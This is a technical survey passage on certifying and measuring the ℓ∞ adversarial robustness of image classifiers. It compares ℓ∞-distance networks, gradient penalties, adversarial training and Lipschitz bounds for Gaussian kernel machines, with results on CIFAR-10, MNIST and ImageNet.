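An ordinary layer is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if the weights into each neuron have an ℓ1 norm of at most 1. Stacking such layers gives a guarantee without any kernel, but severely limits what the network can compute. Suppose the label of an image is 1 if any of its d pixels is on and 0 if all are off. Images with different labels differ by 1 in some pixel, so a classifier could withstand any perturbation smaller than 1/2. But a neuron must split a total weight of 1 among the d pixels, so its output changes by only 1/d when one pixel turns on. Zhang and colleagues proved that no network of this kind, whatever its depth or activation function, can guarantee a radius above 1/(2d) on this task. For d = 3072, that is about 0.04 grey levels.

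The maximum of the pixels solves the task, and it changes by at most ‖δ‖∞. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) introduced a neuron that can compute it:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, where w and b are learned in training. By the triangle inequality, perturbing the input by δ changes the output by at most ‖δ‖∞. This bound holds for every output of a layer, so it also holds for the largest change among them, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation passed to the next layer. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ at any depth and width. The argument fails for Euclidean distances because m outputs that each change by t together move a Euclidean distance of t√m.

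Certifying an image takes one pass through the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general certificate for ℓp perturbations. The prediction cannot change if the perturbation's ℓp norm is smaller than the top class's lead over the runner-up divided by L · 2^(1/q), where L is the Lipschitz constant and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ∞-distance network, this bound is half the lead, because a perturbation of size ε can lower the top score and raise the runner-up's by up to ε each. At ε = 8/255, a lead of more than 0.063 is enough to certify the prediction.

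Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, proved that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net can certify every training image at radius r if images with different labels are always more than 2r apart in ℓ∞. The network is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its first layer computes the distance to each training image, and its second selects the smallest distance for each class. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, well above the usual budget. Like a kernel machine, the network compares an input with stored examples, but it memorises the training set, which does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

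Training such networks is difficult. The gradient of ‖x − w‖∞ generally has only one nonzero coordinate, so each update changes very little. The usual remedy is to train with ℓp distances and raise p from 8 to 1000. This temporarily destroys the guarantee, because at p = 8 the Lipschitz constant of a six-layer network can be as large as 568. A loss that required a fixed lead then worked badly, and only 1.62% of training images reached that lead. Zhang and colleagues instead began with an ordinary classification loss and gradually shifted to one that rewards a sufficient lead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 40.06%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

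SortNet (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) generalises the distance neuron by sorting values by size and adding them with geometrically decreasing weights, instead of keeping only the largest. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained it with ten million additional generated images and reached 41.78% certified accuracy, compared with 39.72% for their best result without those images. On CIFAR-100, generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.20% to 17.28%.

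Newer methods train ordinary ReLU networks so that a separate procedure can prove bounds on their outputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the following CIFAR-10 results for one such method, AD-CERT. The SortNet result at 8/255 is the one Altstidl and colleagues obtained with generated images.

| ℓ∞ budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
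|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.75% | 41.78% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At the small budget, SortNet loses much of its accuracy even on unperturbed images, which limits its certified accuracy. At 8/255 it keeps its lead even without generated images, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget. Brau and colleagues report that adversarial training reaches 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that robustness is not proven.

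Most of the networks that Brau and colleagues review limit Euclidean changes instead, and one of them suggests how much the √d conversion loses in practice. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 42.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ2 budget of 108/255. Dividing that budget by √d gives the same certified accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget of 1.95/255, but AD-CERT certifies a much higher accuracy at 2/255. The network's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 was 68.8%, so the conversion may miss many images that are safe. At 8/255, its accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%, compared with about 35% for networks trained to give ℓ∞ guarantees.

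## Did the ℓ∞ penalties make neural networks more robust?

Bietti and colleagues tested robustness on one network, VGG-11 (a plain 11-layer convolutional network), and one dataset, CIFAR-10. They trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) with stochastic gradient descent, halving the step size every 30 epochs. They then attacked each trained network with 40 steps of PGD, bounding the perturbation in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and plotted accuracy under attack against accuracy on clean images. They trained with each method at several strengths, so each method gives a curve. Stronger regularisation usually lowers clean accuracy, so one method beats another only if it is more robust at the same clean accuracy.

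### The tests on CIFAR-10

Matching the norm helped adversarial training. Under ℓ∞ attacks, networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations did better than networks trained on ℓ2 perturbations.

The choice of norm made little difference for loss-gradient penalties. Networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty, which by duality suits ℓ∞ attacks, behaved much like those trained with the ℓ2 penalty.

The Euclidean penalties on the network's output, ‖f‖_δ² and the squared gradient norm, also gave some robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, even at large budgets. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the global stability that comes with a small RKHS norm. It can also be explained more simply, without the RKHS norm, since a penalty that halves every coordinate of a gradient halves its ℓ1 norm as well as its ℓ2 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had less success with another output penalty, the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which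 acts on differences between the gradients of the class outputs. At high strengths, it gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than loss-gradient penalties or adversarial training.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the best method depended on the strength of regularisation. Loss-gradient penalties did well at small strengths, where they kept clean accuracy high. Adversarial training did better at larger strengths. Bietti and colleagues explain this by saying that the linear approximation behind the loss-gradient penalty fails there. The ‖f‖_δ² penalty was useful against large perturbations.

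Bietti and colleagues show the ℓ∞ results only as curves, without a table of accuracies or repeated runs. The curves support a ranking of the methods on this network, but they provide little evidence about small differences and none about other architectures or larger images.

### Clean accuracy with few training images

The same paper compares the norms in a table, but for a different purpose. Bietti and colleagues trained on only 1,000 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy on clean test images, to see which penalties help a network generalise from little data. They chose each method's settings using 10,000 further labelled images. With random flips and crops of the training images, the test accuracies were:

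| Training images and network | Weight decay | ℓ2 gradient penalty | ℓ1 gradient penalty | PGD-ℓ2 | PGD-ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, VGG-11 | 51.32% | 55.19% | 54.88% | 51.25% | 51.17% |
| 1,000, ResNet-18 | 44.85% | 49.30% | 49.06% | 45.80% | 45.31% |
| 5,000, VGG-11 | 72.80% | 75.38% | 75.25% | 73.18% | 73.05% |
| 5,000, ResNet-18 | 73.06% | 75.22% | 74.48% | 72.53% | 72.75% |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties both raised accuracy by about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points over weight decay. The two penalties differed by less than a point in every row, and the sampling error of a single accuracy is about half a point with 10,000 test images. Adversarial training gained little in either norm. Without flips and crops, the differences between the penalties were less consistent. The ℓ1 penalty was 0.9 points ahead of the ℓ2 penalty on VGG-11 with 1,000 images, and 2.0 points behind on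 ResNet-18.

Bietti and colleagues repeated some comparisons on ten fresh subsets of the data and tested them for statistical significance, but they did not do this for ℓ1 against ℓ2. All of these accuracies were measured without an attack. They show that the choice of norm hardly affects the penalty's value as a general regulariser, but it could still have a large effect on ℓ∞ robustness, or none.

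### Why did the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties behave alike?

Bietti and colleagues suspect either that the ℓ1 norm has corners, which stochastic gradient descent may handle poorly, or that both penalties control the same notion of complexity. The nearly proportional gradient norms that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured seem to support the second explanation, but they also fit the first. If the optimiser fails to push gradient coordinates to zero, gradients stay dense under an ℓ1 penalty, and the ratio of the two norms does not change. Measuring this ratio in networks trained the usual way therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

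A better test would change only the optimisation, by using smooth activations and an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Networks trained with each penalty could then be compared under a strong ℓ∞ attack at equal clean accuracy. If poor optimisation was the cause, the ℓ1 penalty should now produce sparser gradients and more ℓ∞ robustness than the ℓ2 penalty. If both penalties control the same complexity, they should improve together.

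The adversarial training results count against the strongest version of the shared-complexity explanation. If a single quantity determined robustness in both norms, PGD-ℓ2 at a suitable budget should have matched PGD-ℓ∞ against ℓ∞ attacks, but it did not. This does not prove that the optimiser was the problem, because adversarial training also accounts for how the loss curves within the budget, which a penalty on the gradient at the original image ignores.

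Some evidence also conflicts with the finding itself. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, a thesis-length study from 2018, trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that those with ℓ1 gradient penalties tended to resist ℓ∞ attacks better than those with ℓ2 penalties. Adversarial examples made for the ℓ1 networks also transferred less well to other networks. But the study used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and accuracy against single-step attacks can greatly overstate robustness. One network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on single-step attacks at one point had 52% accuracy against the single-step attack and 9.8% against 100-step PGD.

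Later experiments have often kept the Euclidean training and changed only the attack. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) trained networks against ℓ2 attacks or with a spectral-norm penalty, and reports that its conclusions also held under ℓ∞ attacks. It reached the same conclusions for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks or with the equivalent penalties. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) trained all its defended models for an ℓ2 budget and used ℓ∞ attacks only to measure transfer. That design can show whether Euclidean training helps against ℓ∞ attacks, but not how much more robust the models would be if they were trained for ℓ∞.

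### How much a stronger attack changes

Forty steps of PGD was a reasonable attack in 2019. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, an ensemble that needs no tuning. It combines versions of PGD that adapt their step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to an evaluation crisis, after stronger attacks broke many defences that relied on gradient masking.

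Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a single-step method, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw similar drops, from 46.66% to 39.60% for their ℓ1-penalised network and from 48.85% to 42.05% for their adversarially trained network. The ℓ∞ curves of Bietti and colleagues are therefore probably several points too high, but the order of the methods may well be right.

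After publication, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues strengthened their attack to 100 PGD steps, the default in their released code, and redrew their trade-off curves with it. Their best-documented network, which combines ℓ2 adversarial training with a limit on spectral norms, keeps about 47.04% accuracy under this attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1. They invite readers to try to break it. There is no corresponding figure for ℓ∞ perturbations.

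### Gradient penalties at full strength

Finlay and Oberman put the squared ℓ1 penalty through a harder test in the same year. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and counted an image as safe only if it survived them all. On most images PGD found the smallest perturbation, but on a significant share one of the other attacks did. Their networks used ReLU activations. Converted from error rates, the accuracies were:

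| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, weight 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

The penalty makes the network more robust, raising accuracy at 8/255 from 1% to 41%. Finlay and Oberman call it competitive with adversarial training, which they put only about 5 points ahead. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 leads by roughly that much at 8/255, but the one trained at 8/255 leads by 12.7 points, although its clean accuracy is lower. Adversarial training at 2/255 also beats the stronger penalty in all three columns, though only narrowly in the 2/255 column. Training with the penalty takes less than half as long as adversarial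 training.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman used only the ℓ2 penalty, so their results show how well a Euclidean penalty protects against ℓ∞ perturbations. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2/255, the stronger penalty raised this accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, accuracy rose from 1.1% to only 4.1%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activations, using the plain ℓ1 loss-gradient penalty and no perturbed images. Both defences started from the same kind of pretrained network. Under AutoAttack, the results were:

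| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected for a penalty based on a linear approximation. The comparison at the two smaller budgets may favor the penalty, since adversarial training at those budgets might have done better. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

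Small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for it in several ways. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% under a direct 100-step PGD attack. If the gradients were masked, one would expect the transferred perturbations to be more effective than the direct attack. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the allowed perturbation grew. Finally, they tried PGD steps along the gradient, as in an ℓ2 attack, while keeping the ℓ∞ limit. This left 65% accuracy, so the sign step was more effective, as the linear model predicts.

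### What smooth activations explain

How well the penalty worked depended mostly on the activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with the ℓ1 penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 6.8% with ReLU, 30.0% with GeLU and 30.6% with SiLU, the last two of which are smooth. Adversarial training with the same three activations gave 31.6%, 32.6% and 33.4%.

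Bietti and colleagues used ReLU and an optimiser that does not adapt its step sizes, so poor optimisation may well have held their gradient penalties back. But this does not explain why the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties behaved alike. The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient disturb a penalty in either norm, whereas the proposed explanation concerns the corners of the ℓ1 norm, which remain when the activation is smooth. Comparing the two penalties on networks with smooth activations could separate these explanations, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not train any network with an ℓ2 penalty.

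Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks show that using ReLU doesn't always lead to failure. Their penalty measures a slope over a short step instead of differentiating through an exact gradient, and they used smaller images, so several things could explain the different result.

The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the loss behaves a short distance from the original image. At the clean images, the ℓ1-penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, and almost the same curvature. The penalty had therefore reduced the curvature too, although it directly penalises only the gradient. Along the direction of an attack, however, both the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network. Its average departure from linearity under random perturbations within the budget was also about 2.3 times as large.

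Results from applying the penalty at perturbed images fit this diagnosis. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with the penalty at adversarial images, its robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%. The penalty at images with Gaussian noise gave 52.04%. Neither gain is large, and the better one requires searching for adversarial images, which gradient penalties were meant to avoid.

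Another experiment bears on the idea that predictions should depend on a few salient regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its output gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' size. It kept 35.02% accuracy at 4/255, well below the accuracy achieved with the ℓ1 penalty but far above zero. Robustness therefore seems to depend on where a network's gradient is concentrated as well as on its norm, although training for alignment may also have shrunk the gradients indirectly.

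### Against current benchmarks

The leading ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 come from adversarial training with large networks and many synthetic images. As of April 2026, the best network on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, after training with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The MeanSparse entry scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowers that to 73.10%.

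Comparing a gradient penalty directly with the leading model would mix the effects of method, network size and amount of data. The CIFAR-10 results below, at 8/255, help separate them. The ℓ1 result is from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, and the rest are from RobustBench.

| Network | Defence | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial training, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
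| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial training, 100 million generated images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Fast adversarial training | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.74% | 39.60% |
| ResNet-18 | Curvature penalty | 83.11% | 38.50% |

On the same small architecture and without generated images, the ℓ1 penalty's robust accuracy is less than 4 points below that of fast adversarial training. Other adversarial training recipes do better, reaching up to 52.48% on a ResNet-18 without extra images. That is 6 points below the PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images, although the two recipes also differ in other ways. Whether generated images would help a gradient penalty is an interesting open question, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that small gradients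 on training images do not carry over well to test images.

In the table, the fast adversarial training entry from RobustBench has higher clean and robust accuracy than the penalised CIFAR-10 network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Their penalised network had 8 points more clean accuracy than their own adversarially trained network, but that network had a clean accuracy of only 69.81%.

The penalty compares better on ImageNet. Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) averaged the 30 defended ImageNet models on RobustBench and found 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at 4/255. The ℓ1-penalised Swin network is above both averages. Its clean accuracy is 6.4 points below the ordinary network's, while Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points relative to undefended networks of the same architecture. But many of the 30 models are older or smaller, and a larger Swin network with adversarial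 training reaches 59.56% robust accuracy.

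## Can the ℓ∞ sensitivity of a kernel machine be bounded?

A gradient penalty controls a neural network's gradient only at or near the images in its training batches. A kernel machine is easier to analyze across the whole input space because its gradient has an explicit formula. The ℓ1 norm of that gradient is easy to compute at a given input, but it describes only the effect of tiny perturbations. A guarantee for larger perturbations requires an upper bound on ‖∇f‖₁ at every input the attacker can reach, which is much harder to find.

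### A bound from the RKHS norm

Write ∂ⱼf for the partial derivative of f in coordinate j. Since f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, this derivative is ⟨f, ∂ⱼΦ(x)⟩, where ∂ⱼΦ(x) is the velocity of the feature vector as coordinate j changes. For the Gaussian kernel this velocity has length 1/σ, because a small change t in one coordinate moves the feature vector by about t/σ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

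|∂ⱼf(x)| ≤ ‖f‖/σ.

Adding up d such bounds gives ‖∇f(x)‖₁ ≤ d‖f‖/σ, which is too pessimistic. The d velocities are perpendicular to one another, so f cannot have the largest possible slope in all of them at once. They are also perpendicular to Φ(x), which always has length 1. The squared components of f in these d + 1 directions add up to at most ‖f‖²:

f(x)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖₂² ≤ ‖f‖².

It follows that

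‖∇f(x)‖₁ ≤ √d · √(‖f‖² − f(x)²)/σ.

The gradient must be small wherever the score is close to its limit ‖f‖. The factor √d remains in the bound, and some form of it must appear for any kernel.

The bound can be very loose. Take the earlier machine f(x) = K(x, a) − K(x, b), with σ = 1, ‖a − b‖₂ = 2, f(a) = 0.865 and ‖f‖ = 1.315. Suppose the inputs have 784 coordinates and a and b differ only in the first. At a, the bound on ‖∇f‖₁ is 27.7, but the true value is 0.27. An ℓ∞ attacker starting at a needs a budget of 1 to change the prediction, but the RKHS norm guarantees that the prediction is unchanged only for budgets up to 0.865/(28 × 1.315) ≈ 0.023.

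### Lipschitz constants and distributional robustness

A tighter Lipschitz constant would protect against more than attacks on individual images. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues studied an adversary who can alter the whole distribution of the data. The adversary moves probability from some inputs to others, at a cost equal to the amount moved times the distance, in whatever norm one chooses. Moving an amount p over a distance t raises the average loss by at most p·t times the loss's Lipschitz constant in that norm. With a total budget r, therefore,

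worst average loss ≤ original average loss + r · (Lipschitz constant of the loss).

Cranko and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal if the loss is a convex function of the input, as it is for a linear classifier with the hinge loss. For other losses, they bound the gap by a measure of how far the loss is from convex. An ordinary attacker, who moves each image by at most r, is a special case of this adversary, so the right-hand side also bounds the adversarial training loss.

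The gaps can be large. Suppose the only training input is 0, and the loss is 0 up to distance 0.9, rises to 1 at distance 1 and stays there. With r = 0.5, an ordinary attacker cannot raise the loss. The distributional adversary can move half the probability to distance 1, which raises the average loss to 0.5, while the Lipschitz bound is 5.

The equality does not help with Gaussian kernel machines. Their scores are bounded, and a bounded function on the whole input space is convex only if it is constant. For the same reason, the theorem's limit on the gap becomes as large as the Lipschitz term. The evidence for these machines is a simulation of 100 random ones, each built from 100 MNIST images with coefficients between −2 and 2. The Lipschitz bound was close to the loss PGD achieved for ℓ2 perturbations up to 3 and ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.3. But Cranko and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz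 constants with a local search, which can miss the steepest point, so the true gaps may be larger.

### Bounding the gradient from sampled points

Limiting the gradient at many random inputs is an unreliable way to control the Lipschitz constant in high dimensions, because random inputs tend to miss the places where the function is steepest. Cranko and colleagues give the example f(x) = ½(v·x)² on the unit ball, where the gradient is (v·x)v. The gradient is largest at x = ±v/‖v‖₂, but in 784 dimensions a random x is nearly perpendicular to v, and the gradient there is typically about 1/28 of its maximum. The number of random samples needed to get close to the maximum can grow exponentially with the dimension. However, the values of v·x at any 784 linearly independent inputs determine v exactly, and hence the maximum.

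Their method for kernel machines uses the same idea. For the Gaussian kernel, each ∂ⱼf is itself a function in the RKHS, so ∂ⱼf(x) = ⟨∂ⱼf, Φ(x)⟩. Replacing Φ(x) with an arbitrary vector φ of length 1 can only raise the maximum:

max over x of ‖∇f(x)‖₂² ≤ max over ‖φ‖ = 1 of Σⱼ⟨∂ⱼf, φ⟩² = λ_max(M).

Here M is the d × d matrix with entries ⟨∂ᵢf, ∂ⱼf⟩, and λ_max(M) is its largest eigenvalue. In their simulations, this eigenvalue estimate came closer to the true Lipschitz constant than the RKHS norm did, but it isn't always better. For the machine with centres a and b, the true ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 1.21, the RKHS norm gives 1.32 and the eigenvalue estimate gives √2.81 ≈ 1.68.

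Cranko and colleagues estimate M with the Nyström method, which approximates each derivative by a combination of kernel functions centred at sampled points. If the kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, one for each coordinate, only the diagonal of M needs this approximation. The number of samples needed for an error of η then grows only with log d and 1/η². They prove this for periodic kernels and for a Gaussian kernel made periodic by modifying it far from the data. Whether it holds for the inverse kernel 1/(2 − x·z), which is not a product, remains open. The ℓ1 version of the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖₁/σ), is a product, but the method does not apply because the kernel's derivative has a jump and lies outside the RKHS.

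For the Gaussian kernel, one can in fact avoid sampling. The kernel depends only on x − z, so differentiating it in either argument gives the same function up to sign, and the inner products have a closed form. With u = x_p − x_q,

Mᵢⱼ = Σ over p, q of α_pα_qK(x_p, x_q)(1[i = j]/σ² − uᵢuⱼ/σ⁴),

where 1[i = j] is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The same argument gives exact values for periodic kernels.

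### What changes in the ℓ∞ case

Defending against ℓ∞ attacks means limiting ‖∇f(x)‖₁, which is the largest value of s·∇f(x) over all vectors s with entries ±1. The same relaxation bounds it by the maximum of √(sᵀMs) over these sign vectors. The largest eigenvalue of M can be computed quickly, but finding the best sign vector is NP-hard in general, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them for an MNIST image. Cranko and colleagues alternate between improving s and improving φ, which may stop short of the maximum. The ℓ∞ case is simpler in one respect, because limiting the gradient of each class output separately is enough, whereas their ℓ2 constraint has to combine the gradients of all ten outputs.

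This bound also has the dimension factor. The average of sᵀMs over random signs is the sum of ‖∂ⱼf‖² over all coordinates. If every training image has the same value at pixel j, as many MNIST images do near the border, that pixel contributes ‖f‖²/σ² despite carrying no information about the class. For the machine with centres a and b, the new bound and √d · ‖f‖ are both 36.8, while the true maximum of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over all inputs is about 15.

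### Tests on three image datasets

Cranko and colleagues trained Gaussian and inverse kernel machines with these constraints on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10. They compared these machines with Parseval networks, which keep their weight matrices close to orthonormal to limit the Lipschitz constant. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and used either ReLU or MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values.

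| Setting | ℓ∞ tests | ℓ2 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Lipschitz limit, all methods | 1000 | 100 |
| Gaussian σ | 1 | 1.5 or 2 |
| Attack | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 100 steps |

The Gaussian machine had higher accuracy than both kinds of Parseval network on all three datasets and in both norms. The inverse kernel machine did about as well as the ReLU network. Cranko and colleagues plot these accuracies against the budget and give no table.

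The CIFAR-10 test is weak evidence about attacks on images, because the attacker changed the 512 features that a residual network had computed from each image, not the pixels. A small change to the pixels could cause a large change in the features.

The ℓ∞ budgets are also very large, since 0.1 is 25.5/255. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can exceed the share of the most common class. That share is 10% on Fashion-MNIST and about 11% on MNIST, and any higher accuracy at 0.5 or 0.6 would only reflect a weak attack. The Lipschitz limit also certifies nothing at these budgets. If each class output can change by 1000 times the perturbation size, then certifying a prediction at 0.1 requires the correct class to lead by 200, while the standard multiclass hinge loss is already zero at a lead of 1.

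To check for gradient masking, Cranko and colleagues took ten MNIST images and tried to turn each into every other class with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 8. PGD succeeded in 89 of 90 cases, and the results looked like the target digits. This shows that the gradients carry information at large distances. A gradient-free attack would also have been a useful check at the smaller perturbation budgets.

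### A certificate for a single input

A global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest place anywhere, but a good classifier should be steep between the classes and nearly flat elsewhere. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko therefore look only at the neighbourhood of one input. Their theorem covers every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, with top class c and a rival class j, it works like this:

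1. Choose a radius R around x.
2. Find G, the largest value of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖₁ over all y with ‖y − x‖∞ ≤ R.
3. The lead f_c(x) − f_j(x) shrinks by at most G‖δ‖∞ inside this box, so class j cannot overtake class c while ‖δ‖∞ is below both R and the lead divided by G.
4. Take the smallest such radius over all rival classes, and choose R to make it as large as possible.

The certificate is exact for linear classifiers. For networks with one hidden layer, it gave ℓ2 guarantees up to eight times larger than those from a global constant.

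Hein and Andriushchenko worked out step 2 only for the Gaussian kernel and the ℓ2 norm. They expand the squared gradient into a sum over pairs of training images and bound each term separately, which they call "quite pessimistic". The 60,000 MNIST training images form 3.6 billion pairs, so they could compute the guarantees only for the best settings. An ℓ∞ version is possible because each term of ∂ⱼf is a product of single-coordinate functions, so its exact range over a box is easy to find, though adding the ranges would again be pessimistic.

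Even with the exact maximum in step 2, the certificate for the example machine at a is only 0.058. The gradient at a is tiny, but ‖∇f‖₁ rises to about 15 once all coordinates have moved by 0.036. Most of that slope comes from coordinates in which a and b agree. Moving them lowers the score towards zero but never makes it negative, and a gradient bound treats this decrease the same as one that could change the sign.

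Hein and Andriushchenko also turn the certificate into a training penalty. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation averages ‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖₂² over the training images and all pairs of classes l and m. Adding the same function to every class output would change the RKHS norm, but not the predictions or this penalty. The RKHS norm also penalises higher derivatives, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider irrelevant to robustness. For a kernel machine the gradients are linear in the coefficients, so training remains a convex problem. It would also be convex with the squared ℓ1 norm, which suits ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST, the ℓ2 penalty gave a lower test error than the RKHS norm and increased the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a prediction. The certified radii were smaller than those of neural networks, probably because the kernel bound is loose.

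### Bounding the score over the whole box

One can also bound the score directly, without using the gradient. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents a verifier called SAVer that replaces each number in the calculation with a range certain to contain it. If the resulting range for the score lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, no perturbation in the box can change the prediction. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the true range may be narrower.

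Interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide when the same variable appears more than once. If x lies between 4 and 6, it puts x − x between −2 and 2. A linear classifier avoids this problem if one first combines the support vectors (the training points with nonzero coefficients) into a single weight vector w. Each pixel then appears once, and interval arithmetic gives the exact bound, ε‖w‖₁. With a nonlinear kernel, each pixel appears once for every support vector.

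Ranzato and Zanella reduce the loss of precision with affine forms, which record how each quantity depends linearly on each input coordinate and collect the remaining error in one extra term. In their example, a support vector machine with four support vectors and a quadratic kernel classifies the point (5, 1), and each coordinate may change by up to 1. Plain intervals bound the score between −9.23 and 12.74, so they can't rule out a change of sign. Affine forms narrow the range to between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the prediction stays the same.

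The Gaussian kernel suits ℓ∞ boxes well because it is a product over coordinates:

K(x, xᵢ) = Πⱼ exp(−(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²/(2σ²)).

Each coordinate moves independently in the box, so one can minimise and maximise each factor separately. The products are the exact extremes of K(x, xᵢ), at the farthest and nearest points of the box. The loss comes from adding the terms. For the machine with centres a and b, and a box of size ε = 0.1 around a:

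| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| K(x, a) | 0.020 | 1 |
| K(x, b) | 0.002 | 0.165 |
| f(x), from the separate ranges | −0.145 | 0.998 |
| f(x), true range | 0.017 | 0.885 |

The lower bound of −0.145 combines two situations that cannot occur together. K(x, a) is lowest when all 784 coordinates have moved by 0.1, but K(x, b) is highest when only the first coordinate has moved. In d dimensions, bounding the two kernel values separately proves safety up to ε = 2/(1 + √d), so the dimension factor returns. Affine forms do not help here because moving any one of the other 783 coordinates up or down has the same effect, which makes that coordinate's linear term zero.

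A little algebra removes the problem in this case. For any support vector z,

K(a + δ, z) = K(a, z) · exp(δ·(z − a)/σ²) · exp(−‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

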